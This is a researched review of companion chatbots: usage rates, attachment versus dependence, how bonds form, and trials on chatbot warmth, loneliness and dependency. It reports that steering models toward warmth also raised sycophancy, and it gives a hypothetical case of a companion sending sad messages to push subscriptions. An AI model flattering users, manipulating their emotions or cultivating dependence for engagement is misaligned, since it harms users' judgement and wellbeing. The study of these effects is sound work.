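# Psychological dependence on companion chatbots, the displacement of human relationships, and why users may miss manipulation

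## What companion chatbots are and what dependence on them means

A companion chatbot is an AI program that people talk to for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not its maker built it for that. Some users talk to a character in a dedicated app, but many more tell a general assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT about their day. The conversations often comfort them. Researchers worry, though, that some users come to depend on the chatbot, that time with it replaces time with people, and that fondness for it makes it harder for users to notice when it is steering them.

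### The products and how they earn money

*Human-like conversational agents as social partners* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 studies and policy documents, sorts chatbots by purpose. Companies build "companion-first" systems around an ongoing relationship with the user. "Assistant-first" systems are general-purpose assistants that people also turn to for support. Therapeutic chatbots deliver a structured health or mental-health programme. They are relevant here mainly because people often confuse their results with those of companion chatbots.

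Replika is one of the best-known companion-first apps. Each user creates a single companion, names it, chooses its looks and may talk to it for years as a friend or partner. Character.AI offers a large catalogue of characters. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes its users chatting with fictional heroes, romantic partners, mentors, therapists and personas they created themselves. Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz work in much the same way as Character.AI. Snapchat added a chatbot called My AI to the app people already used to message their friends, and the chatbot reached more than 150 million users soon after launch. XiaoIce, a companion from Microsoft, had talked with more than 660 million people, according to its developers. Both totals include people who tried the chatbot only once, so they measure reach rather than attachment.

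Li and colleagues repeatedly find the same design features in these products: a name, face or voice; memory that carries over between sessions; replies that mirror the user's mood; personalisation; and presentation as a friend or partner. General assistants now have several of these features, and users supply some of the rest.

Most dedicated companion apps are free to start and earn money from some mix of subscriptions, in-app purchases and adverts. Replika has long reserved its romantic relationship settings for paying subscribers, and Character.AI sells a monthly plan and shows adverts. The companies behind general assistants earn most of their money from subscriptions and business customers, though OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in 2026.

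A company that sells adverts earns more the longer someone chats. A subscription brings in the same amount however much the subscriber talks, and every reply uses computing power that the company pays for, so its profit depends on subscribers not cancelling. Under both models, the company gains when people keep coming back. XiaoIce's developers measured long-term engagement by the number of conversational turns in a session.

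### How many people use them

The most careful figures for adults come from Britain. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,026 people chosen to match the UK census. Over the previous year, 33% had turned to AI for company, social contact or emotional support, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. Only 5% had used a system built for companionship, while 68% of those seeking company or support used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT. The number of people seeking support from AI is probably rising. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (July 2026) reported that people who use AI tools were increasingly turning to them for personal support.

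*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), an Elon University survey from May of that year, found that 27% of US adults who use the internet were "AI companion users". It defined the term broadly, counting anybody who had chatted with an AI for amusement in the past six months. One in five of these users had turned to AI when feeling lonely and 9% had used it for romantic chat, or roughly 5% and 2% of all adult internet users. General assistants were again the most widely used, with 83% of companion users having used ChatGPT in the past six months, compared with 8% for Character.AI. About one in five companion users had given their chatbot a name. People aged 30 to 49 were about as likely to qualify as companion users (38%) as those aged 18 to 29 (36%).

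Romantic use may be much more common among young adults. Utah Policy's *Secret Soulmates*, a notice about a study from Brigham Young University's Wheatley Institute and the Institute for Family Studies, reports that 15% of Americans aged 18 to 30 who are dating, engaged or married regularly use romantic chatbots. That is much higher than Elon University's 2%, and age alone may not explain the gap.

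Published figures for teenagers and children range from 12% to 72%. The lowest comes from *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson et al., 2026), a Pew Research Center survey that asked about emotional support. The highest comes from a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns for children's safety online. CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions* summarises that survey for California's school boards. Three newer surveys fall in between: Common Sense Media's follow-up, *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026); a Gallup poll described in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026); and a survey by the JED Foundation, a mental-health charity, covered in OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026).

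| Source | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues | 1,458 US teens aged 13–17, autumn 2025 | Getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot | 12% |
| McClain and colleagues | The same teens | Casual conversation with a chatbot | 16% |
| Common Sense Media | 1,204 US children aged 9–17, March 2026 | Discussing feelings or personal problems with AI | 37% of AI users (about 32% of all) |
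| Gault, on Gallup | Over 16,000 people aged 15–22 in 16 countries | Using AI as a companion | 33% |
| OPB, on JED | 5,500 US students aged 9–17 | Using chatbots for schoolwork and also for company or when distressed | Nearly two-thirds |
| CSBA, on Common Sense Media | US teens aged 13–17, 2025 | Ever having interacted with an "AI companion" | 72% |

Some of the spread may be real growth, but much of it probably comes from differences in the surveys' questions. A teenager who once asked ChatGPT whether a failed chemistry test would ruin their grades would answer yes to JED's question about using a chatbot when stressed, but might well answer no to Pew's question about emotional support.

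Regular use is far less common than the headline numbers suggest. In the 2026 Common Sense Media survey, 13% of young AI users discussed feelings or problems with AI at least weekly, including 5% who did so daily. These figures are close to those for British adults. Of all the children surveyed, 5% said they would go to a chatbot first with such a problem, while most said they would go to a trusted adult.

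### Attachment, reliance, dependence and addiction

A person can use a chatbot for company every day without depending on it. Several words describe what may develop from such use, and newspapers and researchers tend to use them interchangeably.

Attachment is an emotional bond with a particular chatbot. A woman who looks forward to telling her Replika about work, and feels a pang when she deletes the app, is attached to it. Such attachment is not unhealthy in itself; people also grow attached to dogs and old cars.

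Reliance means counting on a chatbot to get something done, which a user can do without feeling anything for it. One person in the Elon University survey described AI as a tool set up to suit their preferences, and said they would replace it with a better one without any emotion. Studies do not always distinguish reliance from attachment. Kirk and colleagues' markers of attachment include both reliance, such as acting on the chatbot's advice, and separation distress, the sadness a user feels when contact ends.

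Emotional dependence goes further and means relying on a chatbot for comfort so heavily that the user becomes distressed without it or has difficulty limiting use. An example is a student who cannot settle after a quarrel until she has talked it over with her chatbot, and who panics when the service is down one evening.

Problematic use is use that a person struggles to control and that causes harm, whatever they feel toward the chatbot. A man who means to stop at midnight but chats until three and keeps missing his morning shift has this problem, even if he feels no bond with the character and only likes the story they are writing together.

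Addiction is a clinical term for something more severe than dependence. An addicted person's craving is so strong that they carry on despite serious harm and repeated attempts to stop, like a gambler who keeps betting after losing their house. Neither of the two main diagnostic manuals lists a chatbot addiction. Research on addiction distinguishes liking (the pleasure an activity gives) from wanting (the drive to seek it again). The two usually rise and fall together, but someone who keeps opening a social media feed that has bored them for weeks wants it more than they like it. Kirk and colleagues treat this kind of gap as an early sign of dependence.

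The 2026 Common Sense Media report shows why the labels matter. Under the heading "AI dependency", it reports that 20% of young AI users would find a month without AI hard. But 85% of young AI users get help with schoolwork from AI. A student who would find the month hard because he uses AI for algebra relies on it as a tool, and we can't tell from his answer whether he has any feelings for it.

### Two more pairs that people confuse

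Loneliness is the gap a person feels between the social connection they want and what they have. Social isolation means having few social contacts, whether or not the person minds. A first-year student in a crowded hall of residence can be lonely without being isolated, while a retired man who sees one neighbour a week and is content with that is isolated but not lonely. The difference matters for judging companion chatbots because a chatbot could ease a person's loneliness for an evening while leaving them as isolated as before, or more so.

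Persuasion gives people reasons or appeals that they can see and weigh, while manipulation is hidden influence that bypasses their judgement and serves someone else's aim. Suppose a company wants a user to subscribe to its companion app. A message that lists the features and price is persuasion. If the company has the companion send sad messages about growing apart whenever a free trial runs out, that is manipulation, because the user mistakes a sales technique for a friend's sorrow. Emotion alone does not make a message manipulative, since an honest charity appeal is emotional too.

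### How to read the evidence

Much of what researchers know about chatbots and well-being comes from cross-sectional surveys, which collect answers from a group of people once. Such a survey can show how common something is and which things go together. In the 2026 Common Sense Media data, 54% of children who use AI daily feel lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who use it less than once a month or never. This shows that loneliness and frequent AI use go together, but not that AI makes children lonely.

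Chatbot users can be lonelier than non-users even if chatbots have no effect on loneliness. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people where chatbots have no such effect, 300 people are lonely. Half of them use a chatbot, compared with a fifth of everyone else, because the idea appeals more to lonely people. Of the 290 users, 150 (52%) are lonely, compared with 21% of the 710 non-users. A survey would show that users are more than twice as likely to be lonely, but the whole difference would come from who chose to use chatbots.

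A third factor can also produce the link. For example, a child who has just changed schools may be lonelier and have more free time to spend online. Gallup's researchers and the JED Foundation's Kayla Anderson both warn that they cannot tell from their surveys which way the influence runs. It may run both ways. The developmental psychologist Anne Maheux told the US broadcaster NPR, in an article republished by OPB, that based on preliminary data, children in worse mental health seek out AI, and using it may then make things worse.

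In a longitudinal study, researchers question the same people at least twice, so they can see what came first and account for how people were doing at the start. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Such studies are better evidence than a single survey about the direction of cause and effect, but they don't prove it. A divorce between the two surveys could make someone both unhappier and more interested in chatbots, and the people who stop answering may differ from those who stay.

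Researchers often report results of this kind as standardised coefficients, usually written with the Greek letter β. These are expressed in standard deviations, which measure how widely people in the sample differ from one another. Zhang and colleagues report a coefficient of −0.17 between intensity of chatbot use and time spent with others in person. So a person one standard deviation above the average in chatbot use spent, on average, 0.17 standard deviations less time with people than someone of average use who was alike on the other variables in the model. If the standard deviation of in-person time were ten hours a week, that would be 1.7 hours less. This is a modest coefficient. By comparison, the coefficient between intensity of chatbot use at the start and a year later was 0.43. If chatbot use and in-person time were the only two variables in the model, squaring −0.17 would give the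 share of the differences in people's in-person time that the link accounts for, about 3%.

The size of a coefficient is not evidence of cause. Although the study is longitudinal, the researchers took both measurements in the second survey, so this link, like one from a single survey, doesn't show which change came first. Chatting more may lead people to see less of others, or people who already see less of others may turn to chatting.

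A randomised trial assigns people to groups by chance, so lonely people land in every group in about equal numbers, and a later difference larger than luck would produce must come from the treatment. But a trial can compare only the groups it includes. Kirk and colleagues randomly gave people warmer or cooler chatbots for four weeks, which can show the effect of warmth but not what would have happened to the same people without a chatbot. Trials are also short compared with a relationship that may last years, and researchers cannot ethically set out to make somebody dependent.

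Which product a study tested also matters. Li and colleagues found the best evidence of benefit for therapeutic chatbots, which can reduce symptoms over short periods in some settings. For companions that talk about anything, they judge that evidence of a lasting reduction in loneliness is only emerging. A trial in which a structured therapy program eased depression for a few weeks is therefore weak evidence that using Replika for a year would do the same.

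## How people form a bond with a chatbot

Many people first try a companion chatbot out of curiosity. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, by the relationship psychologists Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025), cites a survey of 59 Replika users in which about half gave that reason, while 24% wanted support with loneliness. A bond can still form, and it seems to develop much as a friendship does. The chatbot's human-like cues trigger the user's social habits, and the user confides something personal. If the reply makes them feel heard, they feel closer to the chatbot and confide more.

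### Social habits

People responded socially to computers long before computers could hold a real conversation. ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1966 to imitate a psychotherapist, did little more than rephrase what people typed. Some users felt that it understood them and asked for time alone with it. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues ran experiments in which people were polite to computers and reacted differently to male and female computer voices.

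Nass and Youngme Moon argued in 2000 that people follow social rules with machines without stopping to think. As *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) explains, they distinguished this from anthropomorphism, by which they meant a deliberate belief that a machine has human qualities. Someone can type "thank you" to ChatGPT without believing that it cares about manners.

The habit of applying social norms to computers can wear off. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) describes a 2023 replication in which people no longer did this with desktop computers. But a chatbot gives much stronger social cues. It answers in sentences, asks questions and may bring up last week's quarrel. Nicholas Epley and his colleagues proposed in 2007 that people are more likely to see human qualities in a machine when they want social connection, so a lonely user may be more likely to treat a chatbot as a person.

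### Confiding and feeling heard

Psychologists use the intimacy process model to explain how the bond grows. Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver developed it in the 1980s to describe closeness between people. One person discloses something about themselves and the other responds. If the response makes the first person feel understood, validated and cared for, they feel closer to the other. If a woman tells her chatbot that she froze in a job interview, a reply about how humiliating that must have felt will probably make her feel closer to it than a list of interview tips would. In this model, closeness depends on how she perceives the reply, so it can grow even if the chatbot feels nothing.

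People confide in chatbots. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues describe, participants told a secret to either a person or a chatbot, and independent raters found the secrets equally intimate. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people's comfort with sharing personal information averaged 68 out of 100 across all the chatbots, including the emotionally cool ones. Users often say that a chatbot won't judge them or get tired of them. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) points out that this is a sense of safety from exposure to another person, which is unrelated to how private the system is.

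The best evidence that closeness and disclosure reinforce each other is a three-week experiment, also described in Smith and colleagues' review. Researchers varied how much a chatbot "revealed" about itself, and when it revealed more, users told it more and felt closer to it.

Memory seems to help as well. In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points*, Sumida, Saeki and colleagues (2026) had 24 students talk to a voice chatbot for about five minutes a day over ten sessions. When students felt that it remembered and understood them, they tended to be more comfortable confiding in it at the next session and, in turn, to enjoy that session more. Students also enjoyed a session more when the conversation went smoothly, but this effect did not carry over to the next one. Students who already felt familiar with the chatbot later rated its memory more highly, so the influence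 may run both ways. The study was small and had no comparison group, so these links may not be causal.

In another three-week study, however, people who talked to an older chatbot called Mitsuku told it less about themselves and liked it less over time.

### Feeling cared for by a program

Users generally know that they are talking to software. Smith and colleagues call it "dual consciousness" when someone knows that a chatbot cannot care about them but feels connected to it anyway. One Replika user wrote that, although they knew the companion was an AI, "she does genuinely make me happy". Readers of novels can similarly cry over a character they know is fictional.

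One proposed explanation is that people process a chatbot's message in two steps. At first, the message automatically feels much as if a person had sent it. The user then reflects, more slowly, that a machine produced the words, which can weaken that feeling. People who badly want connection may skip the second step. Researchers have yet to test this account properly, but experiments suggest that knowing a machine is replying weakens the emotional effect less than one might expect. Participants' moods improved equally whether they believed they were confiding in a chatbot or a person.

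In a different experiment, however, participants liked human partners more than Replika and found them more responsive. They talked for 20 minutes to Replika, to a person online or to a person face to face, and the Replika conversations were the most positive in tone. Smith and colleagues suggest that people enjoy being chosen by someone who could have chosen otherwise, whereas a chatbot is friendly to everyone.

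### Short-term relief from loneliness

Feeling heard may also explain why a chat can ease loneliness for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes on one of several activities and measured their loneliness on a 100-point scale just before and after.

| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
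|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with an AI they believed was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Chatting online with another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot reduced loneliness by about seven points, as did the human partner. The three-point fall after YouTube could be chance. The groups were small, partly because the researchers excluded about half of their 601 recruits, who had failed a check question. They report the same pattern with those people included. The human partner was a stranger on a website for paid online tasks, so the result is weak evidence of how a chatbot compares with a friend.

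In a second experiment, 314 people chatted for 15 minutes a day for a week with a companion that remembered earlier conversations, while 362 others only rated their loneliness each day. Loneliness among the chatbot users averaged 36.6 before a session and 30.7 after it, with the sharpest drop on the first day. But people came back each day lonelier than they had left, so most of the relief must have worn off overnight. Loneliness also fell slightly over the week in both groups, which suggests the chatbot did not cause that decline.

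To find out why the chats helped, the researchers gave each of 1,381 people one of three chatbots, all running on the same model with different instructions. One was a caring companion, one was a formal assistant, and one could only help with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant, and it did not fall with the third. The companion scored 71 out of 100 for making people feel heard, compared with 25 for the assistant. In a statistical model, feeling heard explained more of the companion's advantage than ratings of how well each chatbot handled the conversation.

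The experiment gives good evidence that a chatbot with a caring style relieves loneliness more than one with a formal style. The evidence that this happens because people feel heard is weaker, because participants rated both how heard they felt and how lonely they were after the chat. Someone whose mood improved for another reason may rate the chatbot as a better listener.

These sessions all lasted about 15 minutes, the longest study ran for a week, and participants rated their loneliness right after chatting. Not every comparison favours chatbots, even over short periods. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) cites a study in which texting daily with a randomly chosen peer reduced loneliness more than texting with a companion chatbot, although the peers had briefly met in person first. Zhang and colleagues found that sustained companionship with a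 chatbot predicted lower well-being over about a year.

### Four signs of attachment

John Bowlby developed attachment theory to explain how infants bond with the people who look after them, and later psychologists extended it to adults. Turning to an attachment figure for comfort (a "safe haven") is only one of the four signs they look for. The person also seeks closeness to the figure, suffers when separated from it and draws confidence from it to explore the world (a "secure base"). De Freitas argues that users of companion chatbots show all four signs, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

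Regular users seek closeness. In interviews, 14 Replika users described talking to it daily, and some kept the app open while they worked. In a survey, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to a close friend or anyone else except a close family member. ChatGPT users, by contrast, ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship. The difference may reflect the product or the kind of people who choose a companion app.

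Researchers asked Replika users how they would feel if they lost their companion, a pet, or a favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant or car. Users expected to mourn the companion more than anything except the pet, though they did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed by its loss. This suggests that they anticipate grief rather than just annoyance at losing a product. People often misjudge their future feelings, but Kirk and colleagues also found in a trial that warmer chatbots increased separation distress.

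The loneliness experiments support the idea of a safe haven, but most participants weren't turning to a familiar companion in a crisis. Interviews come closer to that situation. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes research by Tianling Xie and Iryna Pentina in which distressed and isolated people formed attachments to Replika when it gave them emotional support and a sense of security.

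De Freitas calls the evidence for a secure base the most tentative. In one six-week study, students who used a wellness chatbot felt more connected to their university than students who received no chatbot. But that chatbot had a health purpose, and the study did not compare it with other kinds of support. This gap in the evidence matters because a secure base gives a child the confidence to go off and play, knowing that a parent is nearby. A companion chatbot that comforts its user without giving that confidence could be a reason to stay in and keep chatting.

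### How the bond develops over several weeks

*How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a four-step account of how people become attached to chatbots, using a survey of 303 US adults who used Replika or Character.AI. The first step is the user's mental model, or what they think the chatbot is. The second is parasocial interaction, a term originally used for the one-sided relationships television viewers have with performers, who, unlike chatbots, cannot reply. The third is engagement in conversation, and the fourth is attachment and signs of dependence.

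The data fitted this chain. Agency (the apparent capacity to think, plan and act) was the only one of seven features of the mental model that consistently predicted parasocial interaction when the researchers controlled for the others. Seeming human mattered less, which may help explain why so many people confide in general assistants that have no face or life story.

The researchers then asked 110 of these users to chat once a week for four weeks with Study Bot, a plain chatbot with minimal instructions. After the first session, users' attachment to Study Bot did not differ significantly from their attachment to their own companion. In the second week, Study Bot fell behind their companion on 16 of 22 measures, including attachment, but the gap began to close from the third week. Hwang and colleagues conclude that companionship can develop within a few sessions.

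The first-week result could also mean that people brought expectations from their existing companion to the new one, a possibility the paper discusses. Someone who had never used a companion might have felt nothing similar. Less engaged participants were also more likely to drop out, which could have raised the later averages even if nobody's feelings had changed. In week four, participants still saw their own companion as more irreplaceable and more capable of feeling than the new one.

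*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), by Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, many of them at Microsoft, included a comparison group. For five weeks, 89 people talked to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi about personal matters for at least ten minutes a day, while 60 others used technology as usual. Attachment rose by 61% in the first group and 28% in the second. These percentages make the change look larger than it was, because moving from 1 to 2 on the study's five-point scale counts as a 100% rise. The difference between the groups could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 64 percentage points.

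By the end, 40% of the active users agreed that they felt attached. One wrote of ChatGPT, "I cried saying goodbye to them on Monday night." The active users' sense that the AI was empathetic also rose by 35%, compared with 9% in the other group. They grew more comfortable discussing stress, health and personal struggles with it, but no more comfortable seeking companionship from it. Many of them seem to have become attached through getting help rather than looking for a friend.

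Dependence did not rise significantly more among the active users, and about 15% of each group reported at least one symptom at the end. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect. Among the active users, people who had already used AI more than once a week reported a larger increase in withdrawal symptoms than infrequent users did, but a smaller increase in attachment. This difference could be due to chance, since the researchers made many such comparisons, but it may mean that a person's need for a chatbot can grow even when their fondness for it does not.

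## What weeks of regular use do to attachment and enjoyment

A person's need for a chatbot might grow while their enjoyment of it fades, an idea that comes from research on addiction. Researchers have followed people for three or four weeks at a time to see whether this happens.

### Liking and wanting

The neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge used the distinction between liking and wanting to explain why people with a drug addiction may increasingly crave a drug without enjoying it more. In their account, repeated use makes the brain's motivation system oversensitive to the drug and to reminders of it, such as the street where the person buys it.

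A gap between liking and wanting is not always a bad sign. The excitement of a new marriage usually settles while the couple's attachment deepens, and few people would call that dependence. A good marriage still gives both partners understanding and support after the novelty has gone. Researchers judging a bond with a chatbot therefore need to measure what people get out of it, as well as how much they enjoy it and how attached they are.

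### Setting a chatbot's warmth

Kirk and colleagues measured all of these in the trial mentioned in earlier sections. They varied the chatbot's relationship-seeking behaviour, meaning signs of personality, feeling and personal investment that invite a social bond. A strongly relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, talks about its "feelings", claims experiences it cannot have had and shows an interest in the user's life, while one that shows very little of this behaviour is formal and keeps to the topic.

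The easiest way to make a chatbot warm or cool is to give it written instructions, but users can undo these, for example by telling a friendly chatbot to act more like a tool. When the researchers tried this on chatbots with written instructions, relationship-seeking behaviour fell by about four points on a ten-point scale. In a trial, a change like this would reduce the difference between the groups.

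They used a steering vector instead. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers that pass through a series of layers. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add at a chosen layer to push the model's behaviour in a particular direction. The team collected thousands of pairs of replies, one friendly and one detached, and adjusted the vector until adding it made the friendly replies more likely and subtracting it made the detached ones more likely.

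If *h* is the model's own numbers at that layer and *v* is the vector, the steered model continues its computation with *h* + λ*v*, where the multiplier λ (lambda) sets the strength of the steering. The trial used five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, with λ at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At zero the model behaves as usual. The two versions with positive λ are the "warm" chatbots discussed below, and the two with negative λ are the "cool" ones.

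In a check with 297 people, ratings of relationship-seeking behaviour rose steadily with λ, and the replies stayed coherent. But the vector also increased sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user. The model's score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. Some of the effects the trial attributes to warmth may therefore come from being agreed with.

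The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour on a ten-point scale. The scores rose by almost one point a year. The typical 2025 model was about as warm as Llama with λ at 0.28, so ordinary assistants already fell slightly on the warm side of the trial's range.

### The four-week trial

The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults (2,026 in the paper's first version) between April and June 2025. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five chatbots and to conversations about either personal and emotional topics or UK policy. They gave half the participants a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. Participants chatted for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and about 90% stayed to the end.

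Another 1,506 people from the same recruitment pool joined a single-exposure study, in which they had one session with one of the chatbots and answered more questions about a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so differences between the studies are weaker evidence than differences between groups within either one. For instance, people who sign up for a month of daily chats may already be keener on chatbots.

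### Enjoyment fell a little and attachment rose

After their first conversation, people rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cool ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap was only 4 points, because people had come to find the warm chatbots less engaging and the cool ones more engaging. Ratings of the warm chatbots fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points overall, while ratings of the cool ones rose by 0.19 points per session, or nearly 4 overall. People did not find the warm chatbots more helpful at any stage.

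Personal topics lost their appeal in much the same way. At first, people who discussed them liked their chatbot about 4 points more than people who discussed policy. The advantage shrank by 0.2 points per session. Averaged over the month, personal conversations were no more engaging than policy debates, and people rated them 4 points less helpful.

Attachment moved in the opposite direction. Averaged over the month, separation distress was 6 points higher with the warm chatbots than with the cool ones. Perceived understanding, which includes feeling connected to the chatbot and understood by it, was 10 points higher. Reliance and comfort with sharing personal information were each 2 to 3 points higher.

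Separation distress rose by about 2 points a week across all the chatbots, and a little faster with the warmer ones. Perceived understanding fell by 1.7 points a week, also faster with the warmer ones. People became sadder about parting from a chatbot even as they felt it understood them less, whereas in a good marriage understanding usually deepens with attachment.

The rise is harder to interpret because most of it came in the fourth week, when the conversations were about to end for good. Every Friday, participants rated how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Some of the increase may be the ordinary sadness people feel at the end of a holiday or a course. Only a longer trial could show whether distress keeps building when the conversations aren't about to end.

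The topic of conversation affected reliance more than the chatbot's warmth did. People who discussed personal matters scored 7 points higher on reliance than those who discussed policy in the first week, and 10 points higher in the fourth. Part of this gap probably arose because reliance included acting on the chatbot's advice, and a chat about poor sleep gives someone more to act on than a debate about environmental regulation.

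Memory made little difference to most outcomes, even though people noticed it. When asked whether the chatbot seemed to remember earlier conversations, those whose chatbot had a memory averaged 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the rest. Its limited effect is surprising because students in a small study by Sumida and colleagues tended to open up more once they felt remembered. The impression of being remembered may matter more than the memory itself. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, those given a warm chatbot still rated it 13 points higher for personalisation than the others rated theirs.

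### Moderate warmth had the strongest pull

The moderately warm version, with λ at 0.5, scored highest for engagement, attachment, seeming like a friend and making people want AI company in future. People liked the full-strength version less and became less attached to it. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel when a robot looks almost but not quite human. A chatbot that gushes about its feelings or recalls a childhood may put people off in a similar way.

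The comparison with addiction is imperfect here, because with drugs and gambling, bigger doses generally mean stronger dependence. The result is still not very reassuring, because the version with the strongest pull of the five in the trial was also the closest to a typical 2025 model.

### Saying goodbye and wanting more

At the end of the trial, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down. Participants could say goodbye to their chatbot or finish at once. The pay was the same either way, so those who said goodbye did so on unpaid time.

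After a month of conversations, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to the chatbot, compared with about 28% in the single-exposure study. Politeness or curiosity could explain why people say goodbye to a program they have just met. The higher figure after a month is consistent with growing attachment, though the two groups may have differed from the start. Within the four-week trial, people who said goodbye had also reported more separation distress than those who left at once (66 points compared with 36).

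Goodbyes were most common with the moderately warm chatbot but also fairly common with the coldest one, and the warm and cool groups did not differ significantly overall. Some people may have wanted a kind word from a chatbot that had been distant all month. Among those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other four versions.

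After the month, people with warm chatbots also rated themselves 6 points more likely to seek company or support from AI in future than those with cool ones. Discussing personal topics rather than policy raised the rating by 7.5 points. In the single-exposure study, neither warmth nor topic had a significant effect a month later, which suggests that it takes repeated contact to change people's intentions.

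On average, participants still saw their chatbot as more of a tool than a friend, but warm chatbots moved their ratings 14 points towards "friend". Warm chatbots also made AI in general seem more conscious, by 11 points.

### Wanting it more while liking it less

Averages can hide differences between people, so Kirk and colleagues checked whether liking and wanting moved in different directions within the same person. For each participant, they estimated the trend in how likeable and engaging the person found the chatbot, as a proxy for liking, and the trend in separation distress, as a proxy for wanting. They then grouped participants by whether each trend went up or down.

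| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Kirk and colleagues call the combination of falling liking and rising wanting a sign of "dependency formation". The 23.0% who showed it did not have a diagnosis. The classification used only the direction of the two slopes and did not require lost sleep, neglected friends or failed attempts to cut down. A person whose Friday sadness rose from 10 to 14 while their enjoyment fell from 80 to 78 could have qualified.

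The figure is also lower than chance would produce. Wanting rose in 68% of participants and liking fell in 41%. If these changes had been unrelated, about 28% of participants (0.68 × 0.41) would have shown both. Liking and wanting therefore tended to move together, as they usually do.

The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more useful than the overall percentage. The researchers expressed it as a "number needed to harm", a measure from epidemiology for how many people must be exposed for one more person to be affected. It equals 1 divided by the difference in risk between the exposed and unexposed groups.

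About one in 23 people with a warm chatbot, or 4%, showed the pattern but would not have done so with a cool one. The paper's odds ratio implies rates of roughly 21% with cool chatbots and 25% with warm ones, so most people who showed the pattern with a warm chatbot would probably have shown it with a cool one too.

Discussing personal topics instead of policy also led to one extra person affected for every 23 people. Combining a warm chatbot with personal conversations, which is closest to how people use companions, led to one extra for every 11. That is about 9 more people per 100, a rise from roughly 18% to 27%. The first version of the paper gave similar estimates of one in 20 and one in 12, or 5 and about 8 extra people per 100.

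The evidence for the combined effect is stronger than that for warmth alone. The researchers used one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in the direction they expected. With two-sided tests, the result for warmth would have been right at the usual threshold for statistical significance, while the combined result would still have been clearly significant. The sorting into four profiles was exploratory, so another team needs to repeat it before anyone relies on the exact numbers.

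### No gain in well-being

Over the month, people felt slightly better right after talking to a warm chatbot than after talking to a cool one, by an average of 2.5 points. The mood lift from warm chatbots weakened with repeated use. De Freitas and colleagues had already found that relief from loneliness largely wore off between daily chats, and a month of better moods did not lead to better health in this trial either.

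Before and after the month, participants answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and social ties. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health. Chatbot warmth had no detectable effect on either score. The plausible effect ranged from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations for emotional health and from −0.02 to 0.10 for social health. These ranges rule out all but a very small average effect of warmth, but they don't rule out a larger effect of having a chatbot at all.

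People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. The personal-topic group finished about level with people in the single-exposure study, who had chatted only once, while the policy group finished slightly better off than them. Kirk and colleagues suggest that personal conversations failed to provide a benefit rather than causing harm. However, this explanation relies on a comparison across two studies, and it isn't obvious why debating health service reform would improve emotional health.

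The trial shows that a chatbot's manner can affect attachment within a month. It is weaker evidence about how much people want to use the chatbot, because the researchers set the timetable and participants couldn't chat late into the night or open the app during dinner. The researchers measured sadness, intentions and one goodbye, but not how often people would have returned by choice.

### People who chose to chat more

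Another four-week trial did let people chat for longer if they wanted to. Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and collected more than 300,000 messages (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, 2025).

The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. They also assigned each person to personal conversations, non-personal conversations or a free choice of topic. At the end, none of the assigned conditions had made a significant difference to loneliness, time spent socialising with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use. The paper's first version gave more weight to some apparent advantages of voice over text than the revised version does.

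In every condition, people who chose to use ChatGPT more tended to end up lonelier, less sociable and more dependent, with more problematic use. People who trusted the chatbot more or found it more likeable also tended to be more dependent.

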